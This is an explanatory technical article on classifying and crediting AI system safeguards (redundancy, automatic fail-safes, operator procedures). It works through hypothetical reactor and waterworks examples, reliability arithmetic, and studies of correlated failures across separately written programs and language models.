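# Technical redundancy and operator procedures in AI robustness assurance

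## What redundancy, fail-safes and operator procedures are

People who build and run AI systems protect them against malfunction with two kinds of safeguards. Some work automatically, such as a spare computer that takes over or a monitor that shuts a valve. Others depend on a person noticing the trouble and stopping the system, taking over from it or restoring an earlier version. Aviation and the chemical industry have relied on both for decades, and lawmakers now expect them in AI systems too. Anyone judging whether an AI system is safe enough needs to know which kind each safeguard is, because the two kinds fail in different ways and need different tests.

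In a hypothetical chemical plant, an AI system controls a reactor. Every few seconds, the model reads temperatures and pressures and sets how fast a reactive liquid flows into a cooled vessel. The reaction gives off heat, and if the liquid flows in too fast for the cooling to remove the heat, the vessel overheats and may burst. Then a memory chip fails in the computer that runs the model. The program hangs, and the feed valve stays wide open, as the last command left it.

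A second computer with a copy of the same model might take over at this point, when it stops receiving the regular signal that the first one sends while healthy. It moves the valve back to a sensible position and production continues. The staff may learn of the fault only from a log the next morning. If the plant has no second computer, the temperature might climb until a switch on the vessel trips at a fixed limit and cuts the power to the valve, which a spring then closes. The batch is lost, but nobody is hurt. An operator in the control room could also press a stop button that closes the same valve, with the same result, but only if they notice the temperature climbing.

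The second computer is technical redundancy, a spare that keeps the system working when a component fails. The EU AI Act uses the term more broadly, to include backup and fail-safe plans. The temperature switch is an automatic fail-safe. It is a built-in safeguard if it came as part of the AI system, and an external automatic safeguard if it belongs to the surrounding plant. The stop button and the person who has to press it together make up an operator procedure.

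### Fault, error and failure

Computer engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though the words are interchangeable in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge the cause to be. In the reactor, the dead chip is the fault, the hung program is the error, and the wrong feed rate is the failure.

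The chain repeats at each level. The computer's failure is a fault in the plant, but the plant itself may not fail. The second computer breaks the chain early, before the wrong feed rate has lasted long enough to matter, while the temperature switch breaks it after the controller has clearly failed but before harm occurs.

Aviation uses the same words differently. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, defines an error as a mistake by the crew, maintenance staff or developers. Anyone who borrows methods from both fields has to check which sense applies.

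A dead chip is also easier to deal with than a fault in the training data. Suppose the model learned from years of data on one supplier's liquid, and the plant switches to a more reactive liquid. Every component still works as its makers built it, but the feed rate is wrong. The fault lay dormant in the training data until the new liquid arrived. Industrial plant operators know a slower version as model drift, in which a model loses accuracy as the process moves away from its training data. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in several other countries, lists drift among the risks that AI brings into such plants.

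### Spares and safe states

The FAA defines redundancy as "the presence of more than one independent means" of accomplishing a function. It can be active or standby. In active redundancy, all the copies run at once and a mechanism compares their outputs. Comparing two copies can reveal a disagreement but not which copy is wrong, so a third is needed to settle it by majority. In standby redundancy, the spare stays out of the control loop until the main component fails. A standby costs less to run, but it can fail unnoticed months before anyone needs it. Active redundancy can also hide failures because, as Avižienis and colleagues point out, a system that smoothly covers for each lost copy may conceal that it is running out of them.

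Fail-safe means that a failure leads to a state that causes little or no harm. A fail-safe system can still fail, perhaps often. Avižienis and colleagues roughly define "little" harm as harm about equal to the benefit of correct service, which would include a lost batch but not a burst vessel. They also distinguish fail-safe systems from fail-halt systems, which fail only by stopping. The controller in the example stopped, but this was dangerous because its output froze.

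Someone therefore has to define the safe state in advance, and "off" is seldom a good enough definition. For this reactor, the safe state is feed closed and cooling running. Cutting all power would stop the cooling pump along with the feed, while the liquid already in the vessel kept reacting. So the pump has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps performing its essential function after a failure because stopping would be dangerous. Similarly, switching off an airliner's engines in flight would not make it safe, so it has more than one.

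A system can often switch to a degraded mode, which delivers less than full service but avoids a stop. CISA advises plant owners to set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system, for example when the model's outputs fall below a safety limit. In the reactor, the non-AI system could be a simple controller with a fixed, slow feed. Yield would fall, but the plant would keep running, and the controller would not depend on the model's training data.

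### Demands, and the chance of missing one

A reactor's temperature switch is idle most of the time, but it must work when the reactor overheats. Engineers call each occasion when a safeguard is needed a demand. The Norwegian research institutions NTNU and SINTEF, in a note on the process industry's main safety standard, describe one as a process state or event that requires a response from the safeguard. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the safeguard does not respond. If the reactor overheats once a year and the switch fails once in 100 demands, the reactor will overheat without protection about once a century.

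The figure depends heavily on testing, because a broken switch looks just like a working one until someone tries it. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, give the usual definition as an average over the interval τ between tests:

PFDavg = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ PFD(t) dt

Here PFD(t) is the chance that the device is already broken at time t after the last test. Suppose this type of switch breaks at random about once in 50 years, and the plant tests its switch once a year. The chance is close to zero just after a test and grows to about 2 in 100 just before the next, with an average of about 1 in 100. Testing twice as often halves the average. Skipping tests for five years raises it to nearly 5 in 100, even though the switch itself is the same.

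The measure has limits that matter for AI. The British safety regulator HSE, citing a 2001 edition of the general standard for such safeguards, limits its simple formulas to cases where demands come no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as the tests. A filter that checks every output of a busy chatbot faces thousands of demands a day. According to NTNU and SINTEF, the standard recommends using the probability of failure per hour for safeguards in continuous use. Software also does not wear out as a switch does. A model that misjudges the new liquid will misjudge it every time, so "1 in 100" for a model describes how often the inputs it misjudges turn up.

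Now add a second safeguard that also fails once in 100 demands. If the two fail independently of each other, the chance that both fail on the same demand is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

Two cheap safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands can together fail only once in 10,000. This calculation is useful but easy to misuse, because it assumes that the failures are independent. The second 1/100 must be the chance that the second safeguard fails when the first has already failed. If both rely on the same temperature sensor or lose power through the same fuse, that chance may be 1 in 10, and the pair then fails once in 1,000 demands. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

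### Keeping a function and giving it up

Redundancy and fail-safety are different aims. Suppose a plant has two valves for stopping its feed, and each fails to close once in 100 demands, independently of the other. If an engineer fits them one behind the other in the same pipe, closing either valve stops the feed, so the feed fails to stop only once in 10,000 demands. However, production halts if either valve closes when it should not. If the engineer instead fits them in two parallel pipes that can each carry the whole feed, production continues even if one valve sticks shut. But both valves must then close to stop the feed, and that fails about once in 50 demands.

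Both layouts use the same number of the same parts, but one readily interrupts the function while the other tends to keep it running. For stopping the feed, they differ by a factor of about 200. Avižienis and colleagues mean this sort of trade-off when they list availability and safety among the attributes that can conflict. An assessor therefore learns very little from hearing that a system has redundancy without also hearing what the redundancy is for.

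With AI, the gap between the aims widens. The second computer in the reactor runs a copy of the same model. This protects well against the dead chip, since chips mostly fail one at a time, but not against the new liquid, because both copies read the same measurements and compute the same excessive feed rate, so comparing them reveals no error. Avižienis and colleagues make this distinction for computing in general. Identical channels suit physical faults, assuming that hardware fails independently, but a design fault that recurs under the same conditions requires separately designed channels. The temperature switch does stop the feed when the new liquid is used, because it responds to the vessel's temperature and ignores the model's reasoning.

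Where stopping is dangerous, redundancy may be the only safeguard. In practice, designers combine redundancy with fail-safes, and the FAA uses "fail-safe" to cover both. Its fail-safe design concept includes eleven techniques, among them backup systems, separation of components, warnings and written procedures for the crew. "Fail-safe" in an aviation document can therefore refer to a spare hydraulic system or a checklist. The FAA adds that one technique is seldom adequate on its own.

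### What assurance means

Robustness assurance is a reasoned case, supported by evidence, that a system's safeguards are sufficient to keep it acceptable under faults and unexpected conditions. The idea is already present in the older definition of dependability, repeated by Avižienis and colleagues, as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". They reserve "robustness" for faults from outside the system, but in discussions of AI the term usually covers internal faults as well.

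Such a case needs a claim that someone could prove wrong, such as "The vessel exceeds its temperature limit less than once in 1,000 years, with either supplier's liquid, given any single fault in the sensors, computers or valves." This specifies the conditions, the faults and the tolerable frequency, whereas "The reactor is robust" is too vague to test. The evidence might include test records for the switch, an analysis of which parts share a power supply, trials of the model on unfamiliar inputs and timed drills with the night shift. The argument then has to explain how this evidence supports the claim and where it is limited.

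For failures that could destroy an aircraft, the FAA looks for a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, but it treats meeting its numerical guidelines as only "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. It also wants to see that no single failure leads to catastrophe. Because testing and calculation cannot cover everything complex software might do, the FAA also relies on development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to show that the developers found and corrected their mistakes. It is hard to see how developers could do the equivalent for a learned model, which has no line-by-line design to check. CISA concedes that AI decisions are difficult to trace and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards critical plants require. For now, it is much easier to show convincingly that a simple safeguard such as a temperature switch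 is safe than to show the same for the model it guards.

The difference between automatic safeguards and operator procedures matters when an assessor gives each safeguard credit, which is the amount of risk reduction it may count for. An assessor can reasonably credit a switch that has its own sensor and ten years of test records with its 1 in 100. Whether the operator with the stop button should get another 1 in 100 depends on how many minutes the operator has to act, what else is going on in the control room, and whether the operator's screen shows the same faulty reading that misled the model. CISA warns that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. It also mentions false alarms that distract staff, and manual skills that fade when the AI does the work. A procedure may be weakest in the very emergency it was written for. On the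 FAA's severity scale, for example, one mark of a hazardous failure is a workload so heavy that nobody can rely on the crew to do its tasks accurately or completely.

Testing equipment also differs from testing operators. A technician can feed a false high temperature into the switch, time the valve, and expect much the same result next month. A drill tests only the people who take part that day, and they may well have known it was coming. Drills are still worth running, but their results are a less reliable guide to how a different crew would respond at four in the morning.

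Responsibility for safeguards is split between the provider, the company that supplies the AI system under its own name, and the deployer, the organization that uses the system in its work. The provider can design and test a built-in safeguard before delivery, but only the deployer can staff the control room, and even a perfectly designed stop button is useless if nobody is there to press it. CISA holds that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and it urges plant owners to assign roles clearly to prevent disputes after an incident. Who is responsible for what depends partly on where the system's boundary is drawn. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish fault tolerance, which a system manages by itself, from maintenance, which needs an outside agent, but they note that a repair counts as fault tolerance if the system is defined to include the people who carry it out. Similarly,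 the reactor operator is outside the AI system but part of the plant.

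## How to sort a safeguard into one kind or the other

At a hypothetical waterworks, an AI system sets how much chlorine goes into the drinking water. Every minute it reads the water's flow, temperature and current chlorine level, then sends a dose setting to a controller, a small industrial computer that drives the dosing pump. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive and far too much can make people ill, so the works cannot keep pumping water to the town with the chlorine off. In its safe state, the chlorine and the outlet pumps are both off, and the town draws on a storage tank.

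The works has six safeguards. The controller caps every dose at a fixed limit. A trip valve closes the chlorine line when an analyser at the outlet measures too much chlorine. A hardware watchdog stops the pumps if the model's computer stops responding. An older controller, which follows simple rules, is on standby to take over the dosing. The outlet analyser also sounds an alarm in the control room, where an operator can press a stop button. An engineer can restore the previous version of the model. The first three safeguards are automatic and the last three are human. The standby controller counts as human because somebody has to switch it on, although most people would probably call it automatic.

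### Drawing the boundary

Sorting a safeguard requires two boundaries. The first surrounds the AI system as supplied and separates built-in safeguards from external ones. A part is inside this boundary if the provider supplied it, wherever it is installed. The provider of the dosing system delivered the model with its computer, the controller with its dose limit and watchdog, the rollback software, and a stop button for the control-room desk, so these are all inside. The trip valve, the outlet analyser with its alarm, and the old controller are outside because the waterworks already owned them.

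The other boundary surrounds each safeguard, and it is easy to leave out parts that belong inside it. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance for chemical sites, includes everything that the safety function requires, down to utilities such as electricity and compressed air. A compressor is therefore part of the safeguard if a valve needs compressed air to close, but not if a spring closes it. The guidance also includes the operator in the safety system if the function requires an operator to act. The safeguard at the waterworks therefore includes the analyser, the alarm, the operator and the switch that cuts power to the pumps, as well as the stop button.

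Listing functions rather than devices helps, because one device can serve several functions. HSE distinguishes trips, interlocks and alarms by what they do. A trip detects that the process has passed a safe limit and brings it back to a safe state. An interlock blocks actions by an operator or the control system that might start a hazard. An alarm alerts an operator to something that needs attention. By these definitions, the dose limit is an interlock on the model's actions. The outlet analyser serves both a trip and an alarm, so it appears twice in the inventory.

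### Five questions for each safeguard

With the boundaries in place, an assessor can put the same questions to every safeguard:

- What detects the problem?
- Who or what decides to act?
- What carries out the action?
- Does the safeguard still work if the AI system or its host, the computer or cloud service that runs it, has failed?
- Who must keep it working after delivery?

A safeguard gets from the first sign of trouble to the safe state through detection, decision and action. If any of these steps requires a person, the safeguard is an operator procedure. Otherwise, it is built-in or external depending on which side of the supply boundary the steps take place. If they take place on both sides, as when the provider's monitor closes a valve that the waterworks owns, the safeguard is best treated as external, because the provider cannot have tested all of it before delivery.

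*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar machines, has a comparable list for monitoring. For each monitored condition, designers should specify the signal, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and the authority responsible for resolving the event. The deadline is useful here too, because the answer "the operator decides" is incomplete unless it states how many minutes the operator has.

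A safeguard stays in the same class whether or not it survives a failure of the AI system, but one that fails with the system can be useless when it is needed. Suppose the dose limit were a few lines in the same program as the model. It would still be a built-in safeguard, but a crash would remove it just when the pump was left without supervision. A limit in a separate controller would survive the crash. HSE wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system, and wants the method of achieving independence to be defined where the two share power, wiring or maintenance staff.

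Who maintains a safeguard does not change its class either, but it shows whom to ask for test records and where the safeguard is likely to decay.

| Question | Built-in safeguard | External automatic safeguard | Operator procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What detects the problem? | A device or program in the AI system as supplied | A device or program, at least partly outside that system | A person, or a device that alerts a person |
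| Who or what decides? | A device or program | A device or program | A person, in most cases |
| What carries out the action? | Equipment in the AI system | Equipment, often the deployer's own | A person, or equipment that a person sets in motion |
| Does it survive a failure of the AI system or host? | Only if it has its own processor and power | Usually, unless it shares a sensor, power supply or network | Only if the alert and the controls bypass what has failed |
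| Who keeps it working? | The provider corrects it, the deployer tests it on site | The deployer or its contractor | The deployer, through staffing, training and drills |

### Hard cases

The word "watchdog" can refer to a safeguard of any class. At the waterworks it is a timer chip in the controller that stops the pumps by itself, so it is built-in. Another works might rent an external automatic safeguard, a cloud service that checks on the model's computer and cuts its access to the pumps if it doesn't respond. A third might pay someone to watch a dashboard, which is an operator procedure. A chip that only lights a warning lamp is also an operator procedure, because someone has to act on the warning. The cloud service depends on the network, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* holds that local protection must remain available when remote services are not. A works with only a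 cloud watchdog would not meet that requirement.

Pressing a stop button is an operator procedure, but the button may share hardware with an automatic safeguard. If an automatic high-chlorine switch uses the same relay as the button, the relay serves two safeguards in different classes. Both safeguards go on the list, with a note that a stuck relay disables both.

People can also trigger an automatic response in unusual ways. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a driver who sees that her self-parking car is about to roll onto the watered ground around a tree. She stands between the car and the tree so that the sensors register an obstacle and the car changes direction sooner. The car's response is automatic, but protecting the tree is an operator procedure because only the driver noticed the problem.

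Standby systems are easy to misclassify because the spare equipment is so visible. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an electricity grid where a second controller takes over at once when the first is compromised. That is an automatic safeguard. At the waterworks, the old controller is powered and calculates sensible doses all day, but it protects nobody until an operator turns a key to connect it to the pump.

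If the works now wires the watchdog to that changeover switch, the standby controller will take over automatically after a computer crash. It will still need the key to take over when the model is running but choosing bad doses, because the watchdog receives its regular signal and does not react. The standby controller then needs two lines in the inventory, one in each class.

A trip does not become an operator procedure just because a person acts after the danger has passed. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless someone has justified it, so an operator will normally reopen the chlorine valve, but by then the plant is already in its safe state. Restarting is a separate function and may well need people. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, notes that reaching a safe state does not mean the task is complete.

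Whether a rollback is automatic or an operator procedure depends on what starts it. It is automatic if deployment software restores the previous model by itself when a measured error rate passes a threshold. It is an operator procedure if a release manager reads the same error rate and orders the rollback, or if the software prepares everything and waits for a click. Timing also matters, because a rollback that takes an hour may be too slow to stop an overdose already under way, even if it prevents the next one.

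Approval gates are the hardest safeguards to sort. Some AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools) must get a person's consent before taking an irreversible action. If nobody answers, the gate blocks the action without any human act. If someone does answer, that person has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and approving everything removes the protection. An assessor can reasonably treat the block on unanswered requests as automatic and the screening of answered ones as an operator procedure.

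### Why a human act decides the class

Even in hard cases, a safeguard gets credit as an operator procedure if the system cannot get from the demand to the safe state unless a person notices, judges or does something correctly. This applies however good the safeguard's hardware is.

The reason is arithmetic. HSE typically assumes that in a well-designed system an operator fails to take the correct action once in 10 demands. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and with continued monitoring of those arrangements, it accepts at best once in 100. Suppose the alarm and button together fail once in 1,000 demands, and the operator fails once in 10 of the demands where they work. The chance that the whole safeguard fails is

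1 − (0.999 × 0.9) ≈ 0.101

If the works buys hardware that is ten times more reliable, the safeguard's probability of failure on demand is about 0.100. Poor hardware would make the safeguard worse, but no hardware can make it more reliable than its operator. HSE applies the same logic when someone claims that an alarm fails less than once in 10 demands. The alarm system "including the operator" then needs a formal safety integrity level, the graded reliability target that safety standards set.

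The figures are rough. HSE offers them as assumptions about chemical plants rather than AI, in guidance written when parts of the main functional safety standard were still drafts. The rule does not depend on these figures. It would still sort safeguards correctly if operators turned out to be as reliable as relays, although it would matter less.

The rule counts only what people must do between the start of the demand and the safe state. Every safeguard also depends on earlier human work, such as choosing the trip limit and calibrating the analyser, and mistakes in that work can disable the valve. The rule excludes this work because a test can reveal a calibration error before the demand, whereas an operator's failure to respond occurs only during the emergency. This distinction is less convincing when the same technician miscalibrates two analysers on the same morning. HSE includes maintenance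 procedures and personnel among the things that protective systems may share, so a shared technician belongs under the question about upkeep.

Temporary settings are a borderline case. Herrmann counts a user's temporary change to a threshold as an intervention. If the waterworks lowers its trip limit before a storm, the trip is still automatic, but the extra protection is an operator procedure if it depends on someone remembering to lower the limit.

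The rule also groups together acts of very different difficulty, which critics could object to. Herrmann orders interventions by mental effort, from briefly interrupting a process, through taking over detailed control, to changing its data or thresholds. Pressing a button is easier than dosing a town's water by hand, which is a good reason for giving different operator procedures different credit, but not for classing the easy ones as automatic. Herrmann also distinguishes these interventions from an emergency stop, which ends the process, whereas an intervention lets the AI resume. This distinction is useful to designers, but both need somebody to act.

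Operators can be valuable even when they receive little credit, because credit measures only what an assessor can count on in advance. Unlike a trip valve, an operator might suspect from a smell of chlorine and three phone calls from customers that the dose is wrong, even though every analyser reports it as normal. HSE similarly says that ordinary alarms are not normally safety-related but help operators to reduce the number of demands on the systems that are.

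The more serious worry is that classing a safeguard as automatic can make it seem more reliable than it is. A second AI model that checks the first counts as automatic because it needs no person, but it may be wrong more often than a tired operator. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) distinguishes structural mechanisms, such as network isolation, which enforce a limit whatever the model does, from classifiers, which judge the meaning of the model's output. The waterworks' dose limit is structural. An AI checker that judges whether a dose "looks reasonable" is a classifier, and it should get no credit until someone has measured how often it misses a bad dose.

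### Why published lists do not settle the matter

Few existing checklists separate the two kinds of safeguard, so an assessor can rarely copy the classes from one. AIChE's *Analyzing Loss-Of-Containment Scenarios with Typical Preventive Safeguards* repeats a definition from chemical process safety that covers "any device, system, or action" likely to interrupt the chain of events or reduce its impact. This definition is sensible for finding safeguards, but it uses "safeguard" for both the valve and the operator.

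*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) turns the Act's requirements into a list of checks. Under technical robustness, it lists fail-over architecture, meaning redundant components that keep the system functioning. The only entry under the heading "Fallback & Fail-safe" is a mechanism that transfers control to a human after a failure. The list has no separate entry for a safeguard that acts automatically, such as a trip valve. A company could therefore satisfy the "Fallback & Fail-safe" heading with an operator procedure alone and then describe its system as fail-safe.

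Buscemi and colleagues also label both entries as "controls", which they define as process-based assurance, in contrast to tests. The label fits fail-over poorly, since the obvious way to check a spare is to disable the main component and see whether the spare takes over. Their list does include deliberate fault injection as a separate test, and they say that the list is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. Its headings become a problem when someone uses them as safety classes.

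Tukur and colleagues, who reviewed 60 studies, mix the classes in a different way. Their guideline on redundancy lists safe model rollbacks as a benefit. A spare that still runs the old version makes a rollback quicker, but a person or another mechanism still has to trigger it. In another guideline, two redundant models control a robotic arm, and a disagreement between them triggers an alert for human review. The system may then revert to a safe fallback mode or wait for an operator's approval. These two responses belong in different classes, even though the redundant hardware is the same.

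Lists of safeguards for AI agents and robots tend to sort them by when they act. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* puts human escalation, automatic rollback and session termination in one category, for whatever happens after detection. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review, puts safe stops, backup controllers and human escalation in a single field of a record format, but adds that each requires its own validity conditions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) discusses automatic shields and human approval together as safeguards at the time of execution, and notes that human oversight costs more and makes the system less responsive. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) separates safeguards that developers apply in training from those they apply at deployment.

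These arrangements are reasonable for their purposes, since someone designing an agent needs to know what happens after detection. But an assessor who gives every "response mechanism" the same credit will overrate the ones that wait for a person. Asking the five questions of each entry in such lists avoids this mistake.

### The waterworks inventory

Applied to the waterworks, the questions give the following result.

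| Safeguard | What detects the problem | Who or what decides | What carries out the action | Survives a failure of the model's computer? | Who keeps it working | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose limit | Controller compares each dose with the limit | Controller | Controller caps the dose | Yes | Provider corrects the software, works tests the limit | Built-in |
| Trip valve | Outlet analyser | Trip relay | Valve closes and outlet pumps stop | Yes | Works | External automatic |
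| Hardware watchdog | Timer chip in the controller | Timer chip | Chip stops dosing and outlet pumps | Yes | Provider supplies spares, works tests it | Built-in |
| Rule-based standby controller | Operator sees an alert or odd doses | Operator | Operator turns the key, old controller doses | Yes | Works | Operator procedure |
| Alarm with stop button | Outlet analyser alerts the operator | Operator | Operator presses the button, which stops all pumps | Yes | Works | Operator procedure |
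| Rollback to the previous model | Engineer reviews the dosing records | Engineer | Engineer starts it, software restores the old version | No | Works and provider | Operator procedure |

Three of the six safeguards are operator procedures, including the standby controller, which looks most like classic redundancy. The trip valve and the alarm are in different classes but rely on the same outlet analyser. If the analyser reads too low, the valve stays open and the alarm stays silent, so their failures are not independent.

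The inventory also has to specify the hazard, because not every safeguard responds to every problem. Suppose the model's computer is working normally but the model outputs too high a chlorine dose. The watchdog does nothing, since the regular signal still arrives. The dose limit helps only if the dose exceeds the cap. The trip valve is the only automatic safeguard that can respond to the actual chlorine level in the water.

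Each row needs a date because a safeguard can change class even if the hardware stays the same. If the waterworks later buys automatic rollback and a software update then adds a "Restore previous version?" prompt, the rollback becomes an operator procedure again, because someone has to confirm it.

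## Backup components and how far they can be trusted

The only spare in the waterworks inventory is an old controller that does nothing until an operator turns a key. Suppose the works wants dosing to continue without waiting for an operator when the computer running the model fails. It could buy a second computer like the first and keep it either running or switched off, install three computers with a voting device, buy a different model as a backup, or rewire the old controller to take over automatically. Engineers would call any of these redundancy, but they protect against different faults.

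### Five kinds of backup

With a hot standby, two identical computers calculate every dose, but only one controls the pump. The other already has the latest readings, so it can take over within seconds. A cold standby is an identical computer that stays switched off until the first one fails. It then has to start up, load the model and collect some readings before it can dose sensibly, which may take minutes.

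Voting among three removes the wait. All three computers calculate a dose and send it to a voter, a simple device in front of the pump. The voter passes on a dose that at least two computers agree on, within a tolerance, and reports the odd one out for repair. If each computer gives a wrong dose with probability p, independently of the others, the vote fails when two or three are wrong:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

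If three computers vote and each is wrong independently with probability p, the probability that at least two are wrong is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, about 33 times lower than for a single computer. For p = 0.5 it is 0.5, which is no improvement, and for higher values of p voting increases the probability of error. Voting also requires a device to compare the outputs, which is easy for doses and multiple-choice answers but hard for free text, where two correct answers may have few words in common.

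The works could instead buy its second model from another supplier, with training data from other towns' records. That model may assess the water correctly after a flood even if the first does not. As a standby, however, it helps only if something detects the first model's error, which the watchdog cannot do.

The old rule-based controller multiplies the flow by a fixed dose and corrects the result for the measured chlorine. It probably wastes some chlorine, but an engineer can read its rules and check them over the whole range of flows. It also can't pick up errors from training data, because it isn't trained.

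| Backup | Dead computer | Outage at the model's host | Error the model itself makes | Wrong sensor reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical hot standby | Covered within seconds | Covered if the spare runs elsewhere | Not covered | Covered only with a separate sensor and a check between them |
| Identical cold standby | Covered after start-up | Covered if the spare runs elsewhere | Not covered | Covered only with a separate sensor and a check between them |
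| Three identical computers with voting | Covered without a gap | Covered if they run in different places | Not covered | Covered if each has its own sensor |
| Different model | Covered | Covered if it runs elsewhere | Sometimes covered, if something detects the error | Covered only with a separate sensor and a check between them |
| Rule-based controller | Covered | Covered if it runs on site | Usually covered, if something detects the error | Covered only with a separate sensor and a check between them |

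### The beta-factor model

Even identical computers do not fail entirely independently, since a leaking pipe above the equipment room can destroy both. Reliability engineers allow for this with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable every channel at once, while the rest affect one channel alone. If each channel fails with probability p, a pair fails with probability

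βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the chance of a shared cause and the second is the chance that both channels fail separately. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

If the two channels failed independently, the pair's failure probability would be 0.0001. With the dependence between them, it is about eleven times that, but still only about one-ninth of a single channel's.

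Nearly all of the 0.0011 comes from shared causes, so adding more spares helps little. A third channel lowers the figure only to about 0.0010, and no number of further channels can lower it below 0.001. Halving β, perhaps by moving the second computer to another building with its own power supply, lowers it to about 0.0006.

The β model is crude. It does not allow for a shared cause that disables two channels out of three, and β is often little more than an informed guess because few sites see enough shared failures to count them. With AI, the worse mistake is to use one β for every type of fault. A β of 0.1 may be reasonable for hardware, but two identical copies of an AI model make the same errors, so β for those errors is 1. Suppose each computer's hardware fails on 1 in 100 demands and the AI model errs on another 1 in 200. The pair then fails on about 0.0011 + 0.005 ≈ 0.006 of demands,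 and the second computer does not reduce the 0.005 that comes from model errors.

### Separately written programs

For a different model, β should be below 1, but it is hard to know by how much. Software engineers faced the same question about ordinary programs decades ago. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write the same program from one specification. The versions run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority result. If the versions fail independently, a system built from a few mediocre programs can be very reliable.

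Knight and Leveson published the classic test of that assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, under instructions not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each also had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a reference program.

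The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. The difference is about 100 standard deviations. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Others overlooked one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them.

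Supporters of N-version programming objected strongly. Algirdas Avižienis, an originator of the method, and his former students argued that the programming was casual, the testing inadequate and the six-page specification too small to allow much diversity. He conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. A UCLA study by the same critics, using six programs in six languages, had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

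Knight and Leveson answered around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They argued that counting identical faults misses the point because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had also rejected independence after examining 20 programs for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

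The reply is convincing on the statistics. It does not show that a stricter process would have made no difference, because nobody had run a controlled comparison, as Knight and Leveson themselves pointed out. Their conclusion was also narrower than the dispute suggests, since they did not claim that voting is useless. In their data, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for three with voting. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about one in a million, so a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated it by a factor of 30 to 40.

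### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the radar experiment with AI systems writing the programs. They combined five coding tools and 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs computed the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them.

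The researchers also formed every trio from the 48 programs and let each trio vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million, which Ron and colleagues regard as strong evidence that the method is useful. However, a single program that failed 10,469 times accounts for more than half of the 387. No trio failed more than 419 times, so voting protected well against one very bad program, though it protected much less against the mistake that many programs shared.

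A broader study found less favourable results. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems in five languages. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, it compared the improvement from voting with the improvement expected if programs failed independently. Voting delivered 43% of the expected improvement with three programs and 44% with five, but less than 30% when every program came from the same model. Voting among five programs raised the success rate from 0.88 to 0.91. Asking the models for unconventional solutions hardly changed how often programs failed together. Failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This limits how far backups can be trusted, because the main model is most likely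 to need one in unusual conditions.

Models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking understates how much agreement to expect, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But more accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A buyer who replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones may get fewer errors, but when both models are wrong, they may be more likely to give the same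 wrong answer.

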